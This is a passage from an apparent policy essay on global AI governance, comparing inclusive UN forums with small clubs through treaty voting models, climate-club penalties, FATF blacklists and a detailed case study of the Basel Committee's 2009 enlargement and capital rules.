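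China has its own reasons for this position. CSIS's analysts think China sees UN governance as a way to blunt American leadership and gain influence, and that rules made by international consensus would dilute American power. The "small circles" include the partners in American chip controls, which hold back Chinese developers. But China is willing to work in small groups that include it. On 28 September its foreign ministry repeated that the UN should be the main channel while welcoming a new two-party AI dialogue with the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

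The United States has been the main opponent. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, criticized many international efforts for promoting "burdensome regulations" and being open to Chinese influence. Kratsios also dismissed existential risk from AI as an "ideological fixation". CSIS analysts conclude that meaningful global governance is difficult without the country that leads in the technology.

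A more flexible UN design would answer only part of this objection. Governments could avoid centralised control by agreeing on common tests and each enforcing them at home. But that would not satisfy an administration that doubts the danger or objects to Chinese influence over the tests. CSIS's analysts read Kratsios as sceptical of voluntary compacts too, so his objection also counts against many possible clubs.

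### Vague texts, experts and voting rules

Critics also doubt that 193 governments can agree on anything precise when each can block a consensus. CSIS's analysts called the resolution that created the Global Dialogue a "minimum common denominator" outcome. Keohane and Nye quote the American diplomat Harlan Cleveland, who asked how you get everyone into the action and still get action.

Camelli and de Mooij concede that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards, so they propose dividing the work. UN members would negotiate a general framework, with separate annexes for the detail. For frontier AI, governments would decide that dangerous models need testing, and specialists would work out how to test them. The UN's scientific panel and national regulators would help develop a common testing method, with shared risk categories and thresholds for what developers must disclose.

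This is close to the combination of vague wording and delegated authority that Abbott and colleagues considered a good response to uncertainty. But it moves some of the dispute to the choice of specialists. CSIS's analysts report that many Western states want an independent panel chosen on merit, while many developing countries stress the right of states to shape it. The people who know most about testing frontier models also tend to work for the companies that build them or for the governments that host those companies. If these people write all the important details, other countries will again have less influence over the rules.

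An inclusive forum can also choose not to require consensus. The parties to the Montreal Protocol try to reach it, but if they fail, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. That majority must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones. The new limits then bind every party, including those that voted against them.

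An AI treaty could use a similar rule. Suppose a new safety requirement needed the votes of two-thirds of the members, including countries with at least 80% of the world's frontier computing power. No small state could block it alone, and neither could China, which has about 15% by the UN panel's figures. The United States could, because the rest of the world has only about 25%. A 20% threshold would let the others pass a rule against American wishes, but if the United States then stayed out of the treaty, the rule would cover at most a quarter of the computing power. Voting rules can therefore deal with minor holdouts, but they cannot make up for the absence of the country with most of the computing power.

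### What is owed and what works

The argument from consent does not depend on results. Even if every country copied a club's rules exactly and enforced them well, Mottley could still say that Barbados deserved a part in writing them. If a universal forum produced weak rules, that would be a drawback of inclusion, but countries could still be owed it. Data on compliance cannot settle this disagreement, because it depends on how people would trade off safety against having a voice.

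The ownership argument can be tested. If it is right, countries with a seat should adopt rules sooner and apply them more faithfully than similar countries without one. The suspicion that clubs favour their members can also be partly tested by checking whose costs the rules raise and whether the rules change when new members join. Lock-in is harder to test in AI because the leaders' advantage in chips and capital would persist for some time under almost any rules.

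However, comparing members with outsiders can mislead. Clubs tend to admit countries with large markets and capable regulators, which would probably comply better anyway. Members may also inspect one another more closely, so a government may obey because others are watching rather than because it helped write the rule. The most useful evidence would come from countries that gained a seat after the rules existed. Their conduct before and after gaining it could be compared with that of similar countries that never got one.

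## The case for starting small and widening later

A club could write strict rules with a few willing members and admit other countries as they become ready to follow them. Supporters hope to combine a small group's speed with an inclusive forum's coverage. Amodei's coalition of democracies and Ó hÉigeartaigh's security group both follow this plan. It can work only if the rules stay strict as the club grows, outsiders have a reason to join, and the founders let them in.

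### Breadth and depth

Political scientists call the number of countries in an agreement its "breadth" and the agreement's strictness its "depth". Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) argue in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that every multilateral agreement has to trade one against the other. Their example is the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Negotiators expected trouble in the US Senate, so they settled for national pledges and reviews, which an American president could accept without a Senate vote. The weaker terms applied to every party, and the United States later left anyway.

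Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that countries could ease this trade-off by joining in the right order, because an agreement that starts with the keenest states and then grows will tend to become deeper than one that starts with everybody.

Gilligan (2004) explains the reasoning in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* with an example of eleven states that pollute the same body of water. The states are numbered from 1, which wants the strictest limit on pollution, to 11, which wants the loosest. A majority vote sets a single limit for all members, so they choose the one that the middle member prefers. If all eleven join at once, they choose state 6's limit. If only states 1 to 5 join, they choose state 3's, which is much stricter.

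The voting rule determines what happens when the other six join. A simple majority of the eleven would move the limit back to 6, so starting small would have achieved nothing lasting. Downs and colleagues assumed that decisions need a two-thirds majority, which here means eight votes. States 4 to 11 have exactly eight votes, so they can loosen the limit only if state 4 agrees. If the states' preferred limits are evenly spaced, state 4 likes a limit of 5 no better than the existing 3, so the members cannot loosen it that far. The founders can also delay admitting each country until it wants a limit close to theirs.

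A consensus rule protects the founders even better, because any one of them can block a looser limit, but it also lets any newcomer block a stricter one. That is a serious drawback for AI, where a rule can weaken without anyone voting to change it. If a club required tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the rule would cover a smaller share of dangerous models each year as developers learned to build equally dangerous ones with fewer calculations.

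### Different duties for different members

Gilligan thinks the trade-off in the eleven-state example comes from the assumption that all members must accept the same limit. In his model, one state proposes a treaty that gives each member a separate limit, and the treaty takes effect if every invited state accepts. If a member cheats, the others punish it by suspending their own restraint for a while.

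He works through an example with five states. Without a treaty, states 1 to 4 would each emit one unit of pollution and state 5 would emit two. State 1 proposes the treaty and can include state 5 or leave it out.

| Pollution under the treaty | All five states join | State 5 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| States 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| State 5 | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

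Including state 5, the dirtiest, makes states 2, 3 and 4 cut their pollution more. State 5's cuts make the treaty worth more to them, so state 1 can ask them for larger cuts and they will still sign. State 1 takes some of the gain by polluting slightly more, but total pollution falls by over a third.

But State 5 would be better off outside the treaty, where it could benefit from the others' cuts without making its own. Gilligan rules this out by assuming that no treaty takes effect if an invited state refuses, though he admits that real treaties usually don't require every relevant state to ratify. His model therefore shows that a reluctant member need not weaken the rules for the others, but it doesn't show how to get that member to join.

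In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) objects that agreements with different duties for different countries are unstable. Suppose three countries gain 300 from cooperating and share it equally, but a majority can change the shares. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then make one of those two a better offer, and the bargaining can continue without end. Nordhaus thinks the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which gave countries different emissions targets, had this weakness. He prefers a single carbon price for all countries.

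Gilligan's approach would suit some AI rules. A treaty could require countries with frontier developers to test models before release, and require other countries only to report incidents. A lighter duty for a country like Barbados would not weaken the duty on the United States. It would be harder to give the United States and China different duties, because the government with the stricter test would have to explain to its companies why their main rivals had an easier one. Members would also need equally strict tests if they agreed to accept one another's approvals, since developers would otherwise seek approval wherever it was easiest to get.

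Countries can also divide the subject matter. Cihon and colleagues cite a proposal for separate treaties on different aspects of military AI, such as testing standards, liability and limits on use. A major power that would reject a single treaty covering all of these might still ratify some of the narrower ones.

The history of trade offers evidence for both sides. Gilligan points out that the GATT's founders invited countries widely, including very protectionist ones such as India. But *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a statistical study of trade flows, finds that the GATT and the World Trade Organization had their greatest effect when they had the fewest members. The effect declined as more countries joined and eventually became statistically insignificant. The trade-off predicts this decline, but there could be another cause. Many later members were former colonies that the GATT admitted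 as a formality, and they could have lowered the average effect without loosening other members' obligations.

### The price of staying outside

In the earlier example of six developers, without losses to rivals, following the safety rule costs a developer c = 10 and brings it b = 3, so an outsider loses c − b, or 7, by joining. Now suppose that the members impose a penalty p on every outsider. An outsider will join if

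p > c − b

so the penalty has to exceed 7. With five members, a penalty of 8 cuts the sixth developer's gain from staying out from 15 to 7, and joining, which is worth 8, becomes the better choice. Withholding a reward works in the same way, as with the chips that Amodei's coalition would share only among its members.

One such penalty is a market-access condition, which requires outsiders to meet a club's rules before they may trade with its members. Its force depends on the club's size, because each member can close only its own market. Suppose each member's market is worth 2 to an outsider.

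| Members already in the club | Penalty on an outsider | Outsider's gain if it stays out | Outsider's gain if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 8 |

A club of three cannot attract a fourth member, but a club of four attracts a fifth, and a club of five attracts a sixth. The penalty also keeps the larger clubs together, because a developer that left a club of five or six would save 7 but lose at least 8 in trade.

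Stricter rules need larger penalties. If a more demanding test raised c to 16 and b to 4, the penalty would have to exceed 12, but five members could impose only 10. The club would then face the trade-off between breadth and depth again, because it would have to accept a weaker test or do without its last member.

Nordhaus's climate club applies the same idea to countries. Its members would set a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of the world economy with 15 regions. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the carbon prices he tested.

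In one of his examples, the United States is deciding whether to join a club that has a carbon price of $25 a ton and a 4% tariff, and that the other high-income countries have already joined. If it joined, it would spend an extra $11.6 billion a year on cutting emissions and avoid an extra $3.4 billion of climate damage, so c − b is $8.2 billion. It would also avoid losing $15.6 billion to the members' tariffs and gain $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders. The trade incentive is therefore $52.3 billion, and joining leaves the country $44.1 billion better off.

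At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 2% or 3% was enough to bring in almost every region. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5% to achieve nearly all the possible gains. At $100, most regions preferred to pay the tariff rather than join. With medium tariffs, the average global carbon price was lower under the $100 target than under the $50 target because so few regions took part.

These results assume, generously, that governments care only about national income and that countries would amend trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. Nordhaus also designs the club to attract many countries from the start, and leaves open whether it would begin with a large conference or a few states. His model therefore supports market-access conditions more strongly than starting small, since a few founders might be unable to impose a large enough penalty.

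### How a blacklist puts pressure on outsiders

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a club of about 40 members that the G7 set up in 1989. It writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. These standards have no legal force, but most other countries belong to regional bodies that have committed to them. Expert teams review each country's laws and how it applies them, and FATF publishes lists of countries with serious deficiencies. It asks members to take countermeasures against very few of the listed countries and mainly monitors the rest.

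The political scientist Julia Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that banks supply the missing penalty by treating a listing as a warning about risk and moving money elsewhere. According to UCLA's summary of Morse's book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, banks in the listed country then lobby their own government for new laws.

Morse tested this with quarterly data from the Bank for International Settlements for 2010 to 2015. Morse compared countries' cross-border bank liabilities, a measure of their financial ties abroad, when they were on and off the list, adjusting for inflation, growth and other economic conditions. Liabilities were about 14% lower when a country was listed. Morse also found that listing significantly increased the number of states that made financing terrorism a crime.

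Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, question whether markets punish listed countries. Morse's 14% estimate included only ten countries because of gaps in the economic data. When Case-Ruchala and Nance include all 47 listed countries and 88 others, without the economic adjustments, the estimated fall shrinks to about 2%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. They also find no clear loss of foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. Banks may give the lists little attention because they have many others to check and can buy risk profiles of individual clients from specialist firms.

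Governments still changed their laws to avoid being listed. One official told the political scientist J.C. Sharman that the prospect concentrated minds like "a gun to the head". Governments decide whether to join based on the penalty they expect, and FATF's standards may have spread largely because governments overestimated that penalty. An AI club could benefit from the same mistake, but depending on it would be risky, because the threat might stop working once a few countries had ignored it without harm.

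### Designs for AI

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe an organisation that would set safety standards for advanced AI, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. They compare it to FATF, but say it is an open question how to persuade states to take part. One possibility they raise is offering participants access to frontier systems. Other proposals rely on trade, peer pressure or lower costs.

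Robert Trager, a co-author of that paper, develops the trade option with Ben Harack and other colleagues in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, leaving each state to regulate its own companies. The first states to agree on minimum standards would found the organisation. They would then ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A country would gain access by passing the organisation's assessment of its regulations. Aviation has a similar system. An international body audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the United States restricts new flights by carriers from countries that fall short of international standards.

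In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman propose a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). National regulators and standard-setting bodies would support it, and it would deal directly with the largest technology companies, much as financial regulators deal with the largest banks. If it also copied the FSB's membership and decision rules, the G20 governments would join first, existing members would decide whom to add, and all decisions would need consensus. The FSB's main tools, peer review and publicity, would put less pressure on outsiders than a trade ban. The advantage of this design is that the United States and China, as G20 members, could both attend without accepting a new legal obligation.

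Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports a "Dialogue of Dialogues", in which the UN would connect many small coalitions. Some would pool computing resources, and others would bring governments, researchers and AI laboratories together to write standards on a specific problem, such as detecting deepfakes. Any interested group could start a coalition and decide its rules. Other countries would adopt a coalition's standards because common evaluation methods would spare their developers the expense of separate certification in every market. This lowers c instead of raising p. At Geneva, Costa Rica suggested reaching basic compatibility by 2027, including shared terminology and incident reports that different systems can read. The proposal includes no penalty for outsiders, and Chatham House accepts that the proposal cannot bind the United States or China.

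The United States and China are the hardest countries to attract to any of these designs. In a separate report, Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on companies it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. For China, joining would therefore carry the risk of exposing secrets as well as the burden of the tests.

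A club without the United States would also hurt itself by imposing a trade penalty. In Nordhaus's model, countries gain by charging tariffs on outsiders, but European countries that refused American AI models would lose access to the best ones available. Europe's large market has also not been enough so far to spread its AI rules. Chatham House reports that many governments that might have copied the European Union's approach have turned elsewhere, attracted more by the prospect of investment than by comprehensive regulation.

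Chatham House describes Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, as a "coalition of capabilities", built on exchanges of economic benefits more than on common values. Its members could make those benefits conditional on safety testing, but only if the US government wanted this.

### Whether the founders let others in

In the example of the six developers, the founders benefit from admitting newcomers because each one adds 3 to every member's safety. This can change if members also share something scarce, such as chips. If each existing member lost more than 3 by sharing chips with a newcomer, they would do better to keep the newcomer out.

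Members may also profit from the penalty. In Nordhaus's example, most of the American incentive to join comes from tariffs on countries still outside, and that income disappears once everybody joins. His members cannot keep countries out to preserve it, because any country that adopts the carbon price escapes the tariff. An AI club could protect latecomers in the same way by publishing its entry conditions and letting an independent body judge who meets them. The certification proposal comes closest to this. Amodei's coalition is more likely to stay closed, because its members would choose their partners and rely on keeping chips from adversaries to maintain a military lead.

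FATF shows that a club's rules can spread far beyond its members. Countries all over the world have committed to its standards, but most belong only to a regional body, while the central group's members set the standards and decide which countries to list. Its leading members do not always set a good example. In field experiments by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J.C. Sharman, fictitious customers with suspicious profiles approached banks around the world, and banks in the main financial powers were among the worst at applying the rules.

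A country that gains a seat still inherits rules it did not write. The Basel Committee's 2009 entrants, for example, joined a body that had been setting capital standards for two decades. The voting rules that keep a club strict also make it hard for newcomers to change anything. In the two-thirds version of Gilligan's example, the six late joiners outnumber the five founders but cannot move the limit even to 5.

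Founders could give latecomers more influence by setting a date on which the original rules expire. Cihon and colleagues mention such sunset clauses, along with periodic renegotiation, as ways to keep an institution from becoming too rigid. If a club's testing rule lapsed after five years unless the enlarged membership adopted it again, newcomers would help write the next version, and the members could update it for newer models. But the founders could lose the strict rule that was their reason for starting small. If the eleven states had to set a new limit by simple majority, they would choose 6, the same limit they would have chosen if they had all joined at the beginning.

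## Whether the Basel Committee's rules weakened when it grew

The Basel Committee grew from 13 countries to 27 countries and territories in 2009, and its next full set of rules, Basel III, was stricter than the set before it. The Committee decides by consensus, so the enlargement had more than doubled the number of members able to block a strict proposal. If small clubs write stricter rules than large ones, the Committee's capital rules should have weakened.

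The Committee grew during a severe financial crisis, which would have pushed a committee of any size towards stricter rules, so the effect of the enlargement is hard to separate from that of the crisis. It helps to know how strict the rules were while the Committee was small, and which members asked for softer ones before and after it grew.

### From a bank failure to a common rule

The Committee's first task was to settle who should supervise which bank. According to Esho and colleagues, much of the foreign exchange trading that ruined Bankhaus Herstatt in 1974 had gone through a subsidiary in Luxembourg. The BIS's *History* names the collapse of Franklin National Bank in the United States that year as a second reason for founding the Committee. In 1975 the members agreed on the Concordat, which divided responsibility for a bank's foreign branches and subsidiaries between its home supervisor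 and the supervisors of the countries where it operated, but set no minimum level of capital.

Supervisors soon wanted to measure the capital of a whole banking group. Adding up the accounts of a parent bank and its subsidiary could count the same money twice, once as the parent's capital and again as the capital the parent had put into the subsidiary. In 1978 the Committee recommended consolidated accounts, which treat the group as one bank. These were hard to use while each country defined capital differently, so supervisors had a technical reason to want a common rule.

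The political reason for an international agreement was the Latin American debt crisis. According to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, the nine largest American banks had lent Mexico, Argentina and Brazil the equivalent of 140% of the banks' capital, and all three countries then became unable to service their debts. The US government asked Congress for $8.4 billion to help enlarge the International Monetary Fund, which would lend to the debtors. Congress agreed, but demanded that American banks hold more capital. The banks objected that they would lose business to foreign competitors, particularly Japanese ones, so Congress linked the higher requirements to an international agreement.

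In January 1987 American regulators and the Bank of England published a joint proposal for a common capital standard without the rest of the Committee. New York and London were the leading centres of international banking, and foreign banks faced the possibility that both would apply the standard to them. Japan and the other members could either negotiate a rule they might influence or face one they had not written. The Committee published a draft accord in December 1987, and the Group of Ten governors approved it in July 1988. The Anglo-American proposal had worked much like a condition on market access, although neither country had to close its market.

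The accord's 8% ratio used four fixed risk weights. A bank could ignore its loans to rich countries' governments when it calculated its requirement. It counted loans to those countries' banks at 20% of their value, mortgages at 50%, and most other loans in full.

Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, reports that capital in the banking system rose sharply after the accord took effect, so the rule was at first strict enough to matter. By the late 1990s capital was falling again, partly because banks had learned to exploit the four categories. A loan to a very safe company required the same capital as a loan to an indebted start-up, so banks had a reason to prefer the start-up, which paid more interest. Banks also turned their better loans into securities that needed less capital. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that securities used this way equalled more than a quarter of the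 assets of the ten largest American banks.

### Who gained from the 1988 accord

Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that the accord offered its members no joint gains. In their account, American politicians wanted tighter regulation at home and used an international rule to shift its cost abroad by transferring income from Japanese banks to American ones. The other countries agreed only after the United States used its financial market power to rule out the status quo.

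The Basel Committee gives a different explanation in its official history. Its members feared that capital at the main international banks was deteriorating while risks were growing. They saw an "overriding need" for an accord that would strengthen the banking system and remove unfair competition caused by differing national rules.

These accounts overlap more than they seem to. Equal competition helps banks that previously faced stricter rules and hurts their rivals, so "competitive equality" and "redistribution" can describe the same change. The timing supports Oatley and Nabors's account of the bargaining. The Committee had met for more than a decade without setting a common ratio, then produced a draft within a year of the Anglo-American proposal. It is harder to accept that there were no joint gains, because Japanese depositors are also safer when Japanese banks can absorb larger losses.

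The accord is therefore weaker evidence for small clubs than it first appears. Two countries whose markets everybody needed pressured the others into accepting a strict rule, and they could have pressured a committee of 27 in the same way.

### Basel II and the banks' own models

In September 1998 the Committee announced that it would replace the accord and promised to at least maintain the overall level of capital. It published the new framework, Basel II, in June 2004. The most important change allowed large banks, with their supervisors' approval, to calculate the weight of each loan from their own estimates of risk, such as the probability that a borrower would default. Smaller banks would use standard weights, many of them linked to ratings from credit rating agencies.

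Take again a bank with $100 million of loans to companies and $8 million of capital. At a fixed risk weight of 100%, it needs

$100 million × 100% × 8% = $8 million.

If its own model produces an average weight of 50%, it needs

$100 million × 50% × 8% = $4 million.

The loans are as risky as before, but the bank's capital ratio has risen from 8% to 16%. The bank can use the spare $4 million to support another $100 million of similar loans, or pay it out to shareholders and replace it with borrowing. If it pays the money out and then loses $5 million on its loans, it becomes insolvent, whereas under the fixed weight it would still have had $3 million of capital left.

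Regulators tested the new rules on banks before adopting them. In an American trial that Lall cites, minimum requirements fell by an average of 15.5% at banks using the most advanced version of the modelled approach. In an international trial in 2006, requirements fell by up to 26.7% for such banks and rose by 1.7% for banks on standard weights. On these figures, a committee of 13 rich countries had broken its promise to maintain the level of capital.

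The changes to the rules especially favored large banks on securities made from packaged loans. The Committee's first draft, in 1999, gave the highest-rated of these securities a risk weight of 20%. By 2004, banks using their own models could apply a weight of 7%, so $100 million of the securities required $560,000 of capital instead of $1.6 million. Rated securities of this kind later caused some of the largest losses of the financial crisis.

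American regulators were uneasy about the results and proposed limits, which Tarullo (2006) described to a Senate committee in *Hearing on an Update of the New Basel Capital Accord*. A bank's capital requirement could not fall below 95% of the level under the ordinary rules in its first year, 90% in its second and 85% in its third. The regulators would also revise the approach if total capital at the banks using it fell by more than 10%. Basel standards are minimums, so a dissatisfied member can set stricter rules at home. But several large American banks asked the regulators to drop the limits, and critics warned that foreign banks without such limits would be able to lend more cheaply.

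### Bank lobbying in Basel

Lall thinks the large banks won these concessions because they reached the negotiations first. The Institute of International Finance, a Washington lobby for large banks, asked for more recognition of banks' own risk measurement as early as 1997. Its managing director was a close friend of William McDonough, who chaired the Committee from 1998 to 2003. The Institute also set up a group to advise the Committee before negotiations began. Economists at the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve doubted that banks' internal ratings were good enough. The Committee's first draft gave only a few paragraphs to the idea of using these ratings, but by the middle of 2000 every member supported it.

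Small banks and most developing countries sent their objections too late, in 2001, when the approach was already in the draft. The Reserve Bank of India complained that capital charges for developing countries' banks would rise significantly. The People's Bank of China thought the proposals mainly served large, complex banks in the Group of Ten. When five large developing countries protested at a closed meeting in Cape Town in 2002, McDonough accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

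Tarullo, then a law professor and later a Federal Reserve governor, describes the beginning differently. The large banks wanted to use their own complete risk models, but the Committee refused because the data were unreliable and it could not validate the models. Instead, it wrote its own formulas, which would use only certain estimates from the banks. The banks criticised these formulas severely, and Tarullo thinks they accepted them only when repeated revisions made large cuts in their capital requirements likely. On this account, the regulators rejected the banks' first choice but then gave them much of the same benefit by revising the formulas.

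The political scientist Kevin Young is more sceptical that banks captured the Committee, meaning that it came to serve them instead of the public. He studied the industry's campaigns over Basel II in his doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (Young 2010). In *Transnational regulatory capture* (Young 2012), he addressed the capture claim directly and argued that banks had extensive access to the regulators but that access did not always bring influence.

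The Committee's refusal to accept complete models supports Young. The fall in required capital fits Lall's account better. Lobbying may not have been the only cause, though, since some regulators believed the models measured risk well. A former Committee member told Lall that the industry had convinced them that credit derivatives needed less capital, and that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks".

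The most direct evidence comes from leaked negotiating positions, most of which a trade journal had reported. *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) compares the positions of regulators from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Japan on 30 issues in Basel II and Basel III with those that banks took in public consultations. When a country's largest banks opposed a proposal, the probability that its regulator would oppose it rose by 30%. The effect was stronger when the home banks objected and foreign banks were neutral. Smaller banks' views made no difference, even where those banks had a larger combined share of the domestic market. Regulators who had once worked for large banks were the most likely to side with them.

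The regulators who resisted strict rules in Basel supervised some of the world's largest banks, so they had more reason to object than regulators from countries without such banks.

### The enlargement of 2009

G20 leaders met in Washington in November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Their *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008) partly blamed policymakers and regulators in "some advanced countries" for the financial crisis. It called for emerging and developing economies to have more voice in the international financial institutions, to make those institutions more legitimate and effective. The leaders wanted the Financial Stability Forum, the FSB's predecessor, to admit more emerging economies urgently, and other standard-setting bodies to review their membership promptly.

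Both bodies expanded within months. The Basel Committee (2009) invited seven countries to join in March, including China, India and Brazil. In June it invited the five G20 countries still outside, along with Hong Kong and Singapore. The Financial Stability Forum (2009) doubled its membership from 12 countries and territories to 24 and also admitted the European Commission, shortly before the G20 turned the Forum into the Financial Stability Board (FSB).

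| Body | Members before the enlargement | Countries and territories invited in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, Hong Kong, India, Indonesia, Korea, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey |
| Financial Stability Forum | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Singapore, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States | Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Korea, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Spain, Turkey |

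The chairmen hoped that adding members would lead more countries to accept the rules. Nout Wellink, the Dutch central banker who chaired the Basel Committee, said that new members would help the "global reach and acceptance" of its standards, Investment Executive reported. Mario Draghi, then governor of the Bank of Italy and chairman of the Financial Stability Forum, said the Forum had to include leading emerging economies "to be effective and retain legitimacy". Reuters' *Türkiye to join Financial Stability Forum* (2009) described the Forum as an exclusive club that would now have to pay more attention to emerging markets' concerns. Some newcomers expected influence. Australia's bank regulator, APRA, looked forward to "a strong voice in global banking reform".

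Older members kept the leading positions. Wellink remained chair of the Basel Committee, and Draghi of the Financial Stability Board, while the Committee negotiated the main part of Basel III. Every later chair of either body up to 2025 came from a country that had belonged to it before the enlargement. Working groups of national regulators write the Committee's proposals, which favours countries with large, experienced staffs. Lall names a New York Federal Reserve official, who had handled regulatory policy at the investment bank Merrill Lynch until 2008, as one of the most prominent people formulating Basel III.

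### Basel III compared with Basel II

At their Pittsburgh summit in September 2009, G20 leaders told the Committee to write new capital rules by the end of 2010. It published proposals in December 2009 and the main text in December 2010, so the enlarged Committee was much faster than the smaller one had been with Basel II. A second round of reforms took until 2017.

| Requirement | Basel II | Basel III |
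|---|---|---|
| Total capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | 8% | 8%, plus a buffer of 2.5% |
| Common equity, as a share of risk-weighted assets | 2% | 4.5%, plus the same buffer |
| Extra common equity during credit booms | None | Up to 2.5% |
| Extra common equity for the most important global banks | None | Up to 2.5% |
| Capital as a share of total assets, without risk weights | None | 3% |
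| Assets that a bank can quickly turn into cash | None | Enough for 30 days of stress |

Basel III kept the basic 8% minimum but required more of it to be common equity. Common equity is the shareholders' stake and absorbs losses immediately, while some other kinds of capital, such as subordinated debt, absorb them only after a bank has failed. A bank with $100 million of fully weighted loans needed as little as $2 million of common equity under Basel II. Under Basel III it needs $7 million to avoid restrictions on its payouts to shareholders.

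Lall nevertheless considers Basel III a failure. The minimum of 4.5% was more demanding than it looks. It was less than half the ratio that the largest banks had maintained before the crisis, but those earlier ratios were based on looser definitions of capital and risk. When the Committee applied its new definitions to large international banks in a 2010 study, their average common equity ratio fell from 11.1% to 5.7%. Bringing every bank up to 7% would have required another €577 billion. This was a considerable demand, although economists at the Bank of England thought the best ratio would be at least twice the one agreed in Basel.

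Lall also criticised the Committee for making the 3% leverage ratio, the requirement without risk weights, non-binding until at least 2018, as banks had asked. The ratio has since become a binding standard, and the 2017 reforms added a higher ratio for the most important global banks. Commain (2022) points out that the industry won important concessions in Basel III but also had to accept demanding new tools that it had strongly opposed.

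### Which members wanted softer rules

The Committee weakened several proposals in 2010. It assumed less severe conditions in the 30-day test and let banks count some corporate bonds as liquid assets. It also gave banks until 2019 to meet the new capital requirements in full.

Banks had argued that strict rules would damage the economy. The Institute of International Finance predicted that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would reduce output in the eurozone, the United States and Japan by 3.1% by 2015. The Committee and the FSB estimated the loss at about 0.38% over five years. A month after publishing that estimate, the regulators still decided unanimously against a significantly higher minimum requirement.

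Haselmann and colleagues found that the Committee had weakened, substantially delayed or dropped 11 of the 30 issues they studied. It was more likely to do so when a proposal would hurt one country's large banks more than another's, because the countries' regulators then disagreed and any of them could block a decision. The United States and the United Kingdom, which have large investment banks, opposed many of the rules on trading. European regulators blocked most of the proposals that required more capital.

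One example is Germany's position on the "output floor", which limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. In October 2015 Andreas Dombret, the head of bank supervision at Germany's central bank, called such floors "a reasonable approach". Thirteen months later he listed avoiding an output floor as one of Germany's two main aims in the negotiations. Haselmann and colleagues think German regulators changed their position to help the country's largest bank, which was at risk of falling short of its capital requirement.

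In 2017 the members compromised on a floor, under which a bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what they would be under the standard weights. The bank in the earlier example would need $5.8 million of capital, compared with $4 million under its model alone and $8 million under the fixed weight. The floor recovers a little under half of the capital that the model saved.

The countries that resisted in these examples had all belonged to the Committee before 2009. But Haselmann and colleagues studied only five long-standing members, so their data cannot show whether India or Brazil also opposed strict proposals.

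One Basel III provision does suit some newcomers. It lets countries adopt alternatives if they have too little government debt for their banks to hold all the required liquid assets. Australia was in this position, and its banks could pay their central bank for a guaranteed line of credit instead. This resembles Gilligan's idea of giving members different duties, because it accommodated a few countries without lowering the requirement for everyone else.

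### How the new members used their seats

The political scientist Andrew Walter argues that emerging countries took little part in making Basel III even after they gained seats on the Committee. Emily Jones and Peter Knaack, who study financial regulation in developing countries, argue that regulators from rich countries still dominated the agenda because they had more resources and closer networks.

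The newcomers also joined at a bad time. India, China and South Africa had complained in 2001 that Basel II would favour large banks with their own models. Lall dates the Committee's decision to keep the modelled approach to around mid-2009, just as these countries were taking their seats. His argument about first movers applies to states as well as banks, because regulators and banks had already invested heavily in the models and abandoning them would have been expensive.

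The leverage ratio and the output floor later reduced the advantage of using models. The newcomers might have wanted these changes, but that does not show that they brought them about. The United States already had its own leverage ratio, and Tarullo had urged American regulators in 2006, three years before the enlargement, to propose an international one.

New members may also not have wanted to weaken the rules. In Gilligan's example of eleven states, enlargement loosens a limit because the late joiners prefer a looser one. But the developing countries that objected to Basel II had complained about how much it would help large Western banks. They had little reason to protect those banks from stricter requirements in Basel III, and would have lost by doing so if their own banks competed with the Western ones.

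### Separating enlargement from the crisis

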